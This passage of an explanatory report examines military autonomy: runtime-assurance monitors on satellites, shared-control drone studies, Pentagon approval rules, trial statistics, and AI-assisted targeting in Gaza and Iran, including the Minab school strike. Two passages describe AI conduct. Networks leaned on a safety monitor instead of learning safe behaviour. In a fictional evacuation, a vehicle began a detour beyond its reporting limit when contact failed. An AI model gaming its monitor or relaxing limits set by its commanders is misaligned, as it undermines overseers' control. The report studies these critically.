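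According to *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a planner can limit the mission total directly, but its best action then generally depends on what has already happened. The planner therefore has to keep track of past losses, which makes planning harder. Rare outcomes are also hard to estimate, because 1,000 simulated missions include 50 from the worst 5% but only one from the worst 0.1%.

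### How safety requirements affect the operator's control

A strict safety requirement can take control away from the operator. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) calculated how much control an operator would lose in a simulated surveillance mission in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*. Three participants steered a drone around three areas in turn while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. From their commands, software estimated a strategy, meaning the probability of each command in each situation. The human strategy that the researchers analysed had a 0.496 probability of breaking the safety requirement.

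A program then searched for a strategy that met two requirements while staying as close as possible to the human one. The strategy had to have at least a given probability of reaching the next area safely, and its expected time to get there could not exceed a given number of steps. The program measured closeness by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two strategies gave to the same action in the same situation.

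| Required probability of success | Expected time of at most 20 steps | At most 40 steps | At most 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.380 | 0.126 | 0.054 |
| 90% | 0.598 | 0.163 | 0.100 |

Suppose an operator would send the drone north 70% of the time in some situation. With a difference of 0.054, the combined system still goes north at least 65% of the time. With a difference of 0.598, it might go north only 10% of the time, so the operator would regularly see the drone do something she hadn't asked for.

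Each figure describes only the situation with the largest difference among the model's 15,625 states, and the drone may rarely encounter that situation. Cubuktepe and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives more weight to situations that occur often, which would probably be a better guide to what an operator notices during a mission.

The time limit had a larger effect than the required success rate. At a required success rate of 90%, cutting the expected time from 40 steps to 20 raised the largest difference from 0.163 to 0.598. Raising the required success rate from 70% to 90% at 40 steps added only 0.037. A commander who wants a safer mission without taking much control from the operator should therefore consider allowing more time.

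A better calculation also reduced the difference. For a 70% success requirement without the added time limits, it fell from 0.418 with the team's older method to 0.038 with the new one. Designers should check for such improvements before telling operators that safety requires them to give up control. The new method took about 12 minutes to run, which is too long for many changes of plan during a mission.

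The experiment did not measure trust. Cubuktepe and colleagues cite research that found people prefer to keep control and may not approve of commands very different from their own, so frequent overrides could reduce an operator's trust even when they make the mission safer. The researchers also assumed that the operator would not change her behaviour in response to the machine's help. A real operator might steer harder against the machine, or steer less carefully because she expects it to correct her. Either reaction would change the combined strategy, and the calculated success rate might no longer hold. Engineers would need to estimate her strategy again after she has practised with the system.

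### Overriding a learned controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor simpler than the controller checks each command just before the system carries it out. The monitor lets safe commands through and overrides those that would break a safety limit. Engineers can use this method with a learned controller that is too complex to verify completely.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year US Air Force programme, STARS, that applied this method to satellites. Neural networks learned through simulated practice how to fly around another satellite and inspect it. With researchers at Stanford, the team also proved that one network would always dock successfully from a given region and never crash. But that network controlled docking in only two dimensions, and such proofs currently work only for small networks and fairly simple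 motion.

A monitor can intervene in two ways. A switching monitor predicts where the network's command would take the satellite and switches to a verified backup controller if the path is unsafe. A minimal-change filter searches for the safe command closest to the network's command.

The filter becomes stricter as the satellite approaches a limit. In a simplified example, a satellite must stay at least 50 metres from its neighbour, and each second it may use at most a tenth of its remaining margin. At 70 metres the margin is 20 metres, so the satellite may approach at up to 2 metres per second. If the network outputs a speed of 5, the filter reduces it to 2. At 55 metres the filter would allow only 0.5.

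STARS enforced 14 limits at once. Some kept the satellite from colliding, pointing sensitive sensors at the Sun or draining its battery. Another required a path that would miss the other satellite even if the thrusters failed. The team used the minimal-change filter for most limits and a switching monitor for those the filter's mathematics could not handle, such as total fuel use.

The networks and most versions of the monitor took well under 2 milliseconds per calculation on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, fast enough to update the satellite's controls ten times a second. Hobbs and colleagues do not report times for radiation-hardened processors, which survive best in space but are usually the slowest. In a laboratory where small drones imitated the satellites' motion, the controllers kept performing their task and stayed within their limits despite disturbances.

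The monitor can also make the network itself less safe. When training did not penalise interventions, networks relied on the monitor to take over in risky situations and did not learn to act safely themselves. Penalising each intervention discourages this. Testers should also count interventions during trials, because a system that never breaks a limit may be relying on constant corrections.

Hobbs and colleagues left their operator interface largely untested. The prototype lets an operator rank the limits, change their values or switch some of them off, and a timeline is meant to show when and why the monitor intervened. They planned to study whether the interface improves experienced spacecraft operators' understanding and helps calibrate their trust. Until someone runs that study, the results support the monitor's speed and its ability to keep a satellite within limits, but not an operator's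 ability to judge when to rely on the satellite or when it is safe to switch a limit off.

The method also needs a limit that sensors can measure. A satellite can accurately measure its distance from another satellite, but no sensor directly detects whether the people in a vehicle are civilians. A monitor on an armed drone could therefore block strikes inside a marked hospital zone but could not reliably block every unlawful strike.

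### Weighing harm to people against time

The town-search policy gave a soldier's injury a weight relative to time, and any fixed threshold does so implicitly. Supporters of weighted sums can argue that stating the weight lets a commander or a court examine it. Critics can object that a weighted sum allows any harm to be justified if it saves enough time.

The law of armed conflict puts some choices outside such a sum:

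- Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. No amount of time saved makes it lawful to target civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians.

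A hypothetical attack on an ammunition depot shows how these duties differ from a weighted sum. An immediate strike would kill four civilians on average. A strike eight hours later, when nearby workers have gone home, would kill 0.2 on average. Software that treats one civilian death as equal to 100 minutes of delay gives the immediate strike a penalty of 400 and the later one a penalty of 500 (480 for the delay and 20 for the expected deaths), so it recommends striking now. It would recommend waiting only if a death counted as more than about 126 minutes.

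If the ammunition will still be there after eight hours and the delay has no military consequences, the duty of precaution supports the later strike whatever the weight, because waiting is feasible and gives the same advantage with far less harm. If trucks will take the ammunition to the front within an hour, waiting would lose a military advantage, and the attacker must judge whether the expected deaths are excessive. Time matters in this judgement only if it affects military advantage, people's safety or which precautions are feasible.

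Treating legal duties as constraints doesn't remove judgement. Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and the law gives no formula for comparing them. Distinction also requires judgement, although it seems more absolute, because a machine can never be certain of every identification. An engineer might program a system to attack only when the probability that a target is civilian is 1% or less. Across 1,000 targets at that limit, the system would wrongly attack ten civilian targets on average. The law sets no such percentage, so meeting the programmed limit doesn't necessarily meet the legal duty. Someone must still decide whether the evidence for each target is good enough and whether a further check is feasible.

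Commanders have more freedom to weigh danger to their own soldiers against time, because they can lawfully order them into danger. The choice is harder when a precaution that protects civilians exposes soldiers, as when a patrol must approach a building to see who is inside. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much extra danger soldiers should accept to protect civilians. A single weight for "casualties" would hide that disagreement by counting soldiers and civilians together.

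Designers can combine the methods. The software should first exclude options that the responsible officers have judged unlawful, then apply any caps on serious harm, and use weights only to compare the remaining options. If none remain, it should report that no acceptable option exists and leave the limits unchanged.

### A simulated proportionality assessment

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried to model a proportionality assessment using system dynamics, the method Hussein and colleagues used for operator trust. In their hypothetical case, a cyber attack would disable a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes so that aircraft could enter. It might also cut hospital data links and disrupt control of shipping. A person and an AI system had an hour to assess the attack.

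In the model, the person's trust and the pair's shared understanding increase the authority given to the machine, while uncertainty about the surroundings reduces it. For about the first 30 minutes, the person and the machine learned from each other and the proportionality score stayed slightly positive. Then trust collapsed, the machine lost authority and the score became negative. The score was positive for only 44% of the planning hour, which the researchers treat as a reason to delay, abandon or replan the attack.

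The 44% is a share of simulated planning time, not the probability that the attack was lawful. The law has no rule about how long a score should stay positive. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and the strengths of the influences themselves, and left broader validation to future work.

More seriously, the model makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the machine has. A fall in the person's trust can therefore turn the score negative even if the hospital, the air defences and the planned attack stay the same. Trust may affect how well people assess an attack, but it doesn't change what the attack would achieve. A better model would separate the quality of the assessment from the expected harm and advantage.

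The model illustrates how an assessment can go out of date as conditions change. Maathuis and Cools suggest adding a live source of risk information and random variation in civilian harm. Planners could then study how often new information changes an assessment before an attack, but they would still have to check the predictions against actual civilian harm.

### A commander chooses an evacuation route

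Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional casualty evacuation to show how a commander might set limits for a machine. An unconscious soldier needs immediate surgery, but enemy air defences make a helicopter too dangerous, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast route with a high risk of detection, a partly covered route with a moderate risk, and a well-hidden route that is slow and steep and might exhaust its energy. The commander chooses the partly covered route.

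The story gives no casualty probabilities, so the figures below are invented. They are based on the assumption that each minute of travel adds 0.5 percentage points to the soldier's chance of dying from the wound.

| Route | Travel time | Chance of death from delay | Chance of death from attack | Chance of death from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 minutes | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| Partly covered | 30 minutes | 15% | 4% | 18% |
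| Well hidden | 60 minutes | 30% | 1% | 31% |

With these figures, a 2% cap on the risk of death from attack would rule out every route except the well-hidden one, where the soldier is most likely to die overall. The cap should instead cover death from any cause. Waiting 90 minutes for a helicopter would be worse than taking any of the routes, because the wound alone would carry a 45% risk of death.

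The table also omits the danger to the rest of the unit. In the story, the fast route might draw more fire onto those soldiers, which is one reason the commander chooses the partly covered route. The machine can estimate times and probabilities, but the commander decides how much risk to impose on one soldier for the sake of others, and is accountable for that decision.

The commander also tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and which it is allowed to do without asking. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7%, but the vehicle is in a communications dead zone and its message fails. It starts the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

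Hepworth and colleagues see this as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action that serves the commander's purpose. Stopping to wait for a reply could have led to the soldier's death, and the detour adds only about two minutes to a 30-minute journey. They also argue that an enemy can easily disrupt a machine that needs constant supervision by jamming its communications.

But if a machine gains freedom whenever contact fails, an enemy could jam its communications to make it relax its limits. The commander's approval also came too late to prevent the detour. Whoever sets the limits should therefore decide beforehand which ones the machine may relax when nobody answers. The order could have allowed a detour of up to 10% without contact, but forbidden the vehicle to enter a marked minefield or a street where civilians were sheltering.

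## Approving the system and checking how it performs in war

The commander in the evacuation story could set limits for the vehicle only because others had already tested and approved it for service. The main US rules for approving autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

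### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The design of both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials explained in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A person does not have to approve each shot, and a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

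- work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures
- finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator
- be robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failure.

The directive doesn't define "sufficient confidence" as an error rate. It assigns a senior research official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It is more specific about the operator's display, which must make clear what the operator has to do, what the system will do by itself, and how to switch its functions on and off.

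Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but the Pentagon must then notify Congress.

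Some weapons are exempt from senior review but not from testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify. The exemption depends on the intended targets, so it would still cover a battery that might mistake a crewed jet for a missile.

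The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, such as the mine-hunting vessel, or to other systems that aren't weapons. Software that proposes targets to a headquarters may therefore not be reviewed under it, although a wrong proposal can lead to as many deaths as a faulty missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This definition could also include maps and databases. One way to narrow it would be to cover only software whose output staff pass on as a proposed target.

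### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, recommends tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". No revised text appears to have been public by early October 2026, so designers still have to follow the 2023 version.

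A Pentagon AI memo from January 2026 may show a change in priorities, but it doesn't seem to have repealed the requirement for human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed in March that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement, but the June order to update the directive suggests that the directive was still in force.

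Targeting doctrine has changed more clearly. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved a new version in April without publishing it. The document states that a person currently initiates each action, and it describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. This would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be true, because the official was describing present practice and the AI-initiated actions in the doctrine are a future possibility.

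### How many trials are enough

A system with an error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without an error. For an error rate of 1%, that chance falls to about 5% after 299 trials, so 299 error-free trials are enough to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The number of error-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the error rate, so a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the system makes one error, the 1% claim takes 473 trials instead of 299.

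Many good systems would fail such a test.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 299 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A system with half the permitted error rate will still fail the zero-error test nearly four times out of five. Its developers will be tempted to fix the visible error and test again until a run succeeds, but the 95% confidence applies only to a test planned in advance. Testers who expect a few errors should plan a longer trial that allows for them.

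Testers need to establish the rates of misses and false alarms separately. If 2% of contacts are mines, 300 contacts include only six, and finding all six shows with 95% confidence only that the vessel misses fewer than about 39% of mines. To show that it misses fewer than about 1%, testers would have to lay 300 dummy mines, or reuse a smaller number in different places, and the vessel would have to find them every time. Each set of conditions also needs enough trials. If testers spread 300 error-free trials evenly over six kinds of seabed, the 50 trials on each kind show only that the error rate there is below about 6%.

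The trials must also be independent. Three hundred passes over the same ten boulders mostly test whether the vessel can recognise those ten boulders.

A policy that adapts weakens the claim further, because the trials tested an earlier version. Software that changes every week would need new trials every week to keep the same level of proof. A designer can freeze the policy before testing or restrict how far it may adapt. If the town-search software could vary its health weight only between 0.75 and 0.85, testers could examine its advice across that whole range.

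An adapting opponent can change the conditions under which a system was tested. Suppose a target classifier has an error rate of 0.5% on ordinary vehicles and 20% on a new kind of decoy. If the enemy uses enough of these decoys to make up one in ten of the objects classified, the overall error rate rises to about 2.5%, five times the rate in trials. Further trials on ordinary vehicles would only make testers more confident in the old figure.

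The Pentagon's recent rules for counter-drone systems show why armed forces resist longer testing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delaying a system as well as the risk of using it. Officials must reuse relevant test results from other services and grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. They must also explain every refusal in a signed statement.

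Officials can reasonably consider the danger of delay, since a base without defences may lose people while it waits for approval. They should reuse earlier test results only if the test conditions match those where the system will operate. A drone detector that raised few false alarms over an empty desert may raise many beside a civilian airport. An interim approval should therefore specify where commanders may use the system and what data they must collect there.

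### What trials and wartime logs should record

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's testing director sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and the armed services watch for changes that call for more tests. The same record should serve for a trial and for a war, with these items together for each decision:

| Item | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Time from first sensor contact to decision | Speed, including time spent in queues |
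| Time the reviewer had, and time she used | Whether a proper check was possible, and whether she made one |
| The system's output, confidence and software version | Whether errors follow an update or a false sense of certainty |
| Source and age of the data | Whether old information caused an error |
| Whether the reviewer accepted, checked or overrode the output | Reliance |
| What the object turned out to be | Misses, false alarms and acceptance of wrong outputs |

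Separate averages would hide how these items are connected. Suppose testers plant 100 wrong targets and reviewers accept 36 of them. In quiet periods, when reviewers have five minutes per target, they accept six of 60 (10%). During a surge, when they have one minute per target, they accept 30 of 40 (75%). The overall rate of 36% could understate the errors in an intense campaign, where most targets may arrive in surges.

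The last item in the table is the hardest to collect in war. Staff may never learn who was inside a destroyed building, and the software creates no entry for an enemy vehicle it misses. A headquarters can estimate misses by having analysts search a random sample of the raw images. It can estimate how often reviewers accept wrong outputs by planting false targets, but only in exercises or in a separate stream that cannot reach a weapon, because a planted error in the live stream could kill someone.

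In June 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari (2026) drafted an amendment that would require the Pentagon to report some of this information, including false positives, false negatives and other technical errors, and their consequences. The Pentagon would also have to state whether any system had selected targets or authorised attacks without a person's real-time confirmation. A record of confirmation is much more informative if it includes how long the person took to confirm.

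### The Patriot incidents of 2003

In Iraq, the Patriot battery that killed the US Navy pilot fired within seconds. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Investigators can't calculate an error rate from the three mistaken identifications described earlier without knowing how many friendly aircraft the radars tracked and classified correctly. If the radars misclassified one friendly aircraft in 10,000, they would make three errors on average in tracking 30,000. At that rate, a trial with 3,000 friendly aircraft would have had only a 26% chance of revealing even one error.

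The crew that shot down the Tornado checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none. The missing signal and the radar's classification both suggested an enemy, so more time looking at the same screen might not have changed the decision. Calling someone who knew where friendly aircraft were flying would have given the crew independent information.

The main dispute is over the remedy. Baghdad fell so soon after the Army took the batteries out of automatic mode that nobody can tell whether the change worked.

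### Target nomination in Gaza

The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target was a source for the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* in 2024. Abraham's sources described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people and was right about 90% of the time in a sample that was checked.

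If both figures are correct, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The sources said that reviewers often confirmed only that the target was a man. Spending longer on that check would not reveal that a man had been wrongly marked, so reviewers also needed to check whether the marking was correct.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify each target under international law and its own rules.

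The two accounts disagree about both the machine and the human check. The rules required independent verification, but analysts may not have followed them in the busiest weeks. The other account comes from a few officers, whose experience may not reflect what happened across the whole force. Logs of which files analysts opened, and for how long, could settle much of the disagreement about the human check, but no such logs are public.

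### What the Iran figures establish

The figure of 1,000 targets on the first day of the US campaign against Iran, 28 February 2026, comes from press reports. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports more than 1,000, and War on the Rocks describes the figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours as widely cited.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, gives 13,500 strikes and claims that Maven supported almost all of them. Both figures may be right, because forces can strike one target several times.

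War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is the average interval between strikes, which equals the time per decision only if one person or team makes every decision in turn. If 50 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have 72 minutes per target. Staff may also have examined some targets before the war. The 86-second figure therefore indicates a heavy workload but doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target.

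Stanley's statement doesn't settle the question either. He claimed that the two systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These are probably different tasks, but he didn't say where either measurement starts and ends. The "seconds" could cover only a search, with an hour of human checking still to follow.

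Maven's general role is clearer. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

None of these figures measures accuracy. The official count of 13,000 targets struck would be the same whether 1% of them (130) or 5% (650) were wrong. Higher output can also make a small rise in the error rate much more serious. If a headquarters went from 100 targets a day with 1% wrong to 1,000 a day with 2% wrong, its wrong targets would rise from one a day to 20. Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether the technology worked but how to expand it to more than three million users. His statement gives no error rates to support that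 conclusion.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times gives the death toll as 123 children, while a UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 people killed. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, gives more than 170, most of them schoolgirls. The first figure may be lower partly because it covers only children.

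The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. According to The New Indian Express, an analyst had noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

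Most of what is known about the cause comes from Bloomberg's interviews with officials familiar with an internal Pentagon inquiry. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Officials reportedly acknowledge it, and the UN-backed mission reached the same conclusion |
| The targeting database was out of date | Reported by officials |
| Some staff relied too heavily on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Reported by officials |
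| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence, and its maker, Palantir, denies that its software was at fault |
| An AI system chose the school as a target | Not established |
| People working without AI would have spared the school | Not established |

The third claim describes a form of automation bias that earlier sections called an error of omission. Staff apparently assumed the intelligence was sound because there was no warning. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. A written division of work between operator and machine would have exposed that gap before the war.

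A program can combine its records perfectly and still give the wrong answer when one of them is years out of date. Better image recognition or faster processing wouldn't correct the outdated record. The remedy is to compare each target with a recent image and search other databases for conflicting notes.

That check would not have required many people. If an analyst needed ten minutes per target to examine a recent image for signs of civilian use, a thousand targets would take 167 hours, or 14 analysts working one 12-hour shift. Ten minutes may be too little for a complicated site, but even at an hour per target, 84 analysts could finish in one shift. The officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who work on protecting civilians.

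There is no public information on how long reviewers spent on the school or whether anyone looked at a recent image of it. These are the most important missing facts, because a reviewer who saw the playground and approved the strike would have made a different error from one who saw only a database entry.

The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. Its report isn't binding. The duty to take feasible precautions applies whether staff found a target with Maven or on a paper map, so the question of legal responsibility remains even if AI's role is uncertain.

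### What Congress knew

In March, NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the leaders of the House committee overseeing the armed forces didn't know how the military was using AI against Iran. Mehr News Agency quotes US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as saying there was "no reason to believe" AI had been involved in targeting, but that she needed to know for a fact. Stanley's statement credits Maven with helping forces strike thousands of targets, which is hard to reconcile with Gillibrand's initial remark but supports her view that she needed confirmation.

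Three other senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the evidence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter cited Minab and a second case, in which US forces reportedly aborted an operation after intelligence staff circulated false information that AI may have generated. The senators relied on public reports and didn't independently establish either failure. The second case deserves as much study as the first because investigators might learn what prompted someone to stop the operation in time.

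On 16 September 2026, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions in which AI plays a part. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
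- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

The commission also put Abraham's Lavender article in the record, along with a New York Times report about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. No serving Pentagon official was on the witness list. The commission therefore heard expert criticism of how armed forces use these systems, but it didn't hear the Pentagon's reply or check the criticism against the military's own records.

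### Faster targeting or redesigned oversight

The military case for speed starts with the volume of data. Stanley recalls intelligence analysts who spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Software that alerts them when something appears can spare them much of that work and reduce errors from fatigue. It can also help forces find a missile launcher before it fires or drives away. In an opening assault, speed also helps because hitting many targets at once gives the enemy less time to hide or respond.

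These arguments support fast searching and fast attacks, but they don't all support fast checking. Staff can verify fixed sites in the weeks before an assault and still strike them all in one night. If a government orders the assault at short notice, the force can begin with the targets staff have already verified and add the others later. That would give up some surprise, and a commander might reasonably object if the unverified sites included air defences that threatened his aircraft.

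War on the Rocks calls for redesigned oversight that would use AI. One program could propose targets while another looks for legal, ethical and strategic reasons to reject them. The article draws on British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still end secret peace talks or lose an ally, and no formula can weigh such losses for the commander.

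After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to review intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. Such a checking program works only if it uses different information from the program that proposed the target. If 1% of proposals are wrong and an independent checker catches 80% of those errors, the error rate falls to 0.2%. But if every error comes from one outdated database and the checker uses the same database, the rate stays at 1%, and staff may approve targets more readily because two programs gave the same result. For Minab, the useful information was the analyst's 2019 note, which was in another system.

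War on the Rocks also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. Checking only the proposed targets doesn't solve this problem, because better options may never have reached the list. Auditors should sometimes make their own list from the raw intelligence, without the software, and compare it with the software's list. This is slow, but they need to do it only for a small random sample.

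### Why nobody can yet compare AI with human judgement

Determining whether AI made targeting more or less accurate than people would have been without it requires the error rates with and without AI, and some assurance that the targets were equally difficult. The number of targets, which supporters of Maven can cite, and Minab, which critics can cite, do not provide that comparison.

The Iran campaign may offer no suitable group of human-only strikes for comparison. If Maven supported almost all the strikes, the few it didn't support were probably unusual. Earlier wars are also hard to compare because they had different targets, weapons and workloads. Even a list of every confirmed mistake would miss some errors, because investigators are more likely to hear about a strike on a school than one on an empty warehouse wrongly labelled as a weapons store.

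Missing records make errors harder to trace. Without a log of which outputs a reviewer saw and what she did with them, investigators can't tell whether the machine introduced an error, repeated one from a database or gave a warning that someone ignored. War on the Rocks contrasts this with the mistaken US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. People also make fatal targeting errors, but investigators can question them about their reasoning.

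An armed force could run a fairer comparison without waiting for another war. It could randomly assign several hundred old target files, for which investigators have since established the truth, to teams with and without the software. Some files should contain outdated classifications like the one at Minab, with the correcting note in a separate database. Each team would work once with a generous time limit and once at wartime pace, using different files. If the teams with AI were faster but approved more of the outdated targets, commanders would know how much accuracy they had lost by working faster and which checks to restore.
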